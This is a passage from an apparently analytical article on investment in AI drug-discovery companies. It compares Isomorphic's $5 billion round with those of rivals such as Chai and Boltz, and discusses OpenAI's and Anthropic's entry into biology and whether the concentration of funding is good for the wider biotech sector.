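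Several AI drug companies share some of Isomorphic's attractions, and their rounds give a rough idea of what each attraction is worth.

| Company | Round | Large drugmakers as partners | Backers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | $5 billion, November 2026 | Lilly, Novartis, Johnson & Johnson, MSD | Alphabet, Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Xaira | More than $1 billion, 2024 | – | Foresite Capital |
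| Chai | $400 million, July 2026 | Lilly, Pfizer | OpenAI |
| Boltz | $110 million, November 2026 | Six of the 20 largest | Bessemer, Andreessen Horowitz, F-Prime |

Chai has a platform, a famous AI company among its backers and two of the world's largest drugmakers as customers. Its agreement with Pfizer gives the drugmaker early access to the antibody model Chai-3 and a custom version trained on Pfizer's data. Chai is younger than Isomorphic and concentrates on a narrower range of drugs, which could justify a lower price, but those differences alone seem unlikely to justify a price 13 times lower.

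Boltz, another AI drug design company, announced its $110 million Series A on 18 November, the day after Isomorphic's $5 billion round. Andreessen Horowitz invested in both. It led neither, so it was accepting prices that others had set, but its participation in both makes it difficult to attribute the whole gap between the rounds to different kinds of investor.

A comparison with Boltz explains much of the investment in Isomorphic. Boltz gives away its main models and earns money when customers use its service. Dogum reports that usage among paying customers had grown 50-fold since June, but a company that sells tools usually leaves most of the profit from a successful drug to its customer. Isomorphic keeps its best models to itself and owns some of its drug programmes outright, so if one of those programmes succeeds, its shareholders could earn far more than a supplier would. Isomorphic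 also has to pay for development, which is one reason it needs more money.

On this evidence, a good model and important customers are enough to raise a few hundred million dollars, and a scientist of Baker's standing can help a new company raise a billion. Alphabet's backing is the one major advantage that Isomorphic has and the other three companies lack. Four companies are far too few to separate the effects of these advantages, especially as Isomorphic has nearly all of them at once, but Alphabet's backing probably raised the price more than the investors' statements suggest.

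### OpenAI and Anthropic enter biology

The two largest independent AI laboratories moved into Isomorphic's field during 2026. OpenAI released a model for the life sciences and in October announced it was buying Orchestra Bio, to help its AI agents connect scientific findings with studies and decisions about drug development. Anthropic bought Coefficient and then Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy. Mithril's programmes became the first drugs Anthropic owned. Anthropic also began working with Enveda.

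Their arrival supports the idea that AI can make money in medicine and gives startups more potential buyers. Dimension, a venture firm, quickly exited its investment in Coefficient, which had hardly any staff. Isomorphic is far too expensive for a purchase of that kind, so its investors benefit less from these buyers than the owners of small rivals do.

A general AI system could make specialised platforms less valuable. Before the October acquisitions, Simon Barnett, a partner at Dimension, told GEN that platform companies need a clear view on whether the frontier laboratories might eventually "subsume their technology". Anthropic has since raised almost $120 billion in its IPO and the private share sale alongside it, nearly 17 times what Isomorphic raised in 2026.

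At present, Anthropic's work and Isomorphic's are partly complementary. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, said in May that his team had focused on teaching its model Claude the fundamentals of chemistry and biology, and had bought Coefficient to learn how to plan and manage a drug programme from start to finish. Isomorphic's IsoDDE predicts how molecules behave. An AI agent that plans a drug programme still needs such predictions, but it could get them from an open model such as Boltz-2. If open models became nearly as good as IsoDDE, a general AI lab could assemble a competing system without building every part itself.

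Isomorphic is better protected against this than Chai or Boltz because its sister company, Google DeepMind, is at the frontier of AI. In May, DeepMind published a study of Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents built on Gemini, which proposed new drug targets and new uses for existing drugs. IsoDDE's value is least certain in choosing targets, so Co-Scientist could complement it well. But Alphabet might keep some of that business in DeepMind, and Isomorphic's outside shareholders would then own none of that part.

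The newcomers therefore make it more likely that someone will build a very valuable AI drug business, but less likely that Isomorphic will be without serious rivals. A $50 billion valuation depends both on such a business being very valuable and on Isomorphic facing limited competition.

### Is the concentration healthy?

Zercher thought it was "probably a healthy split" for technology investors to fund companies like Isomorphic while the rest of biotech focused on getting drugs to patients. On this view, the $7.1 billion was money that biotech would not otherwise have received. Greenoaks would not have spent its share on dozens of university spinouts instead, and biotech's usual investors will lose little if Isomorphic fails.

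Others see the same concentration as a sign that investors are passing over young companies. Nelson told BioSpace that seed and Series A financings were on pace for their lowest annual count since before the pandemic. Even a small share of Isomorphic's 2026 money would have made a difference to these companies, since five per cent of it is $355 million, almost twice what BiopharmIQ counted for all seed rounds in the second quarter.

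Zercher is probably right about most of the cash. Seed funding was short for reasons unrelated to Isomorphic, such as the long wait for an exit and the supply of ready-made drugs from China. Andreessen Horowitz's investment in Boltz also shows that a firm can back a very large company and a much smaller one at once. But the two groups of investors are less separate than his phrase implies. GV and Andreessen Horowitz also fund small biotechs, and many pension funds and universities invest in both technology and biotech funds.

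Startups also compete with Isomorphic for staff, and a seed-stage founder can't match the salary that a company with billions in cash can offer a machine learning researcher. However, Isomorphic plans to use part of the Series C to build a "partner ecosystem" for research into how diseases work, according to its announcement. If the partners include small companies or university laboratories, some of the money will reach them.

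A failure at Isomorphic could do more harm than the uneven split of funding. Investors became warier of AI platforms after Exscientia and BenevolentAI disappointed them. A disappointment at Isomorphic would be much more visible, and it might make it harder for a founder with a different method and a good molecule to raise money.

Isomorphic's success has not made it easy for other AI companies to raise money. Eluri reported that by late November investors no longer thought an AI label was enough. Robert Stanislaro of the consulting firm FTI had described a similar mood across biotech in the summer, telling BioSpace that investors would still back companies early when the science was unusually strong, the other backers were good or a result was close.

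AI companies can still raise a lot when they have something more to offer. By September, Capsul News, where Eluri's column appears, had counted AI-enabled companies in half of the year's ten largest biopharma venture rounds. Enveda, for instance, had early results from patients. PsiThera, which had taken one programme from first hits to lead optimisation in four months, raised $25 million to choose a candidate and prepare it for trials. A week later, Isomorphic raised $5 billion, 200 times as much, without naming a target.
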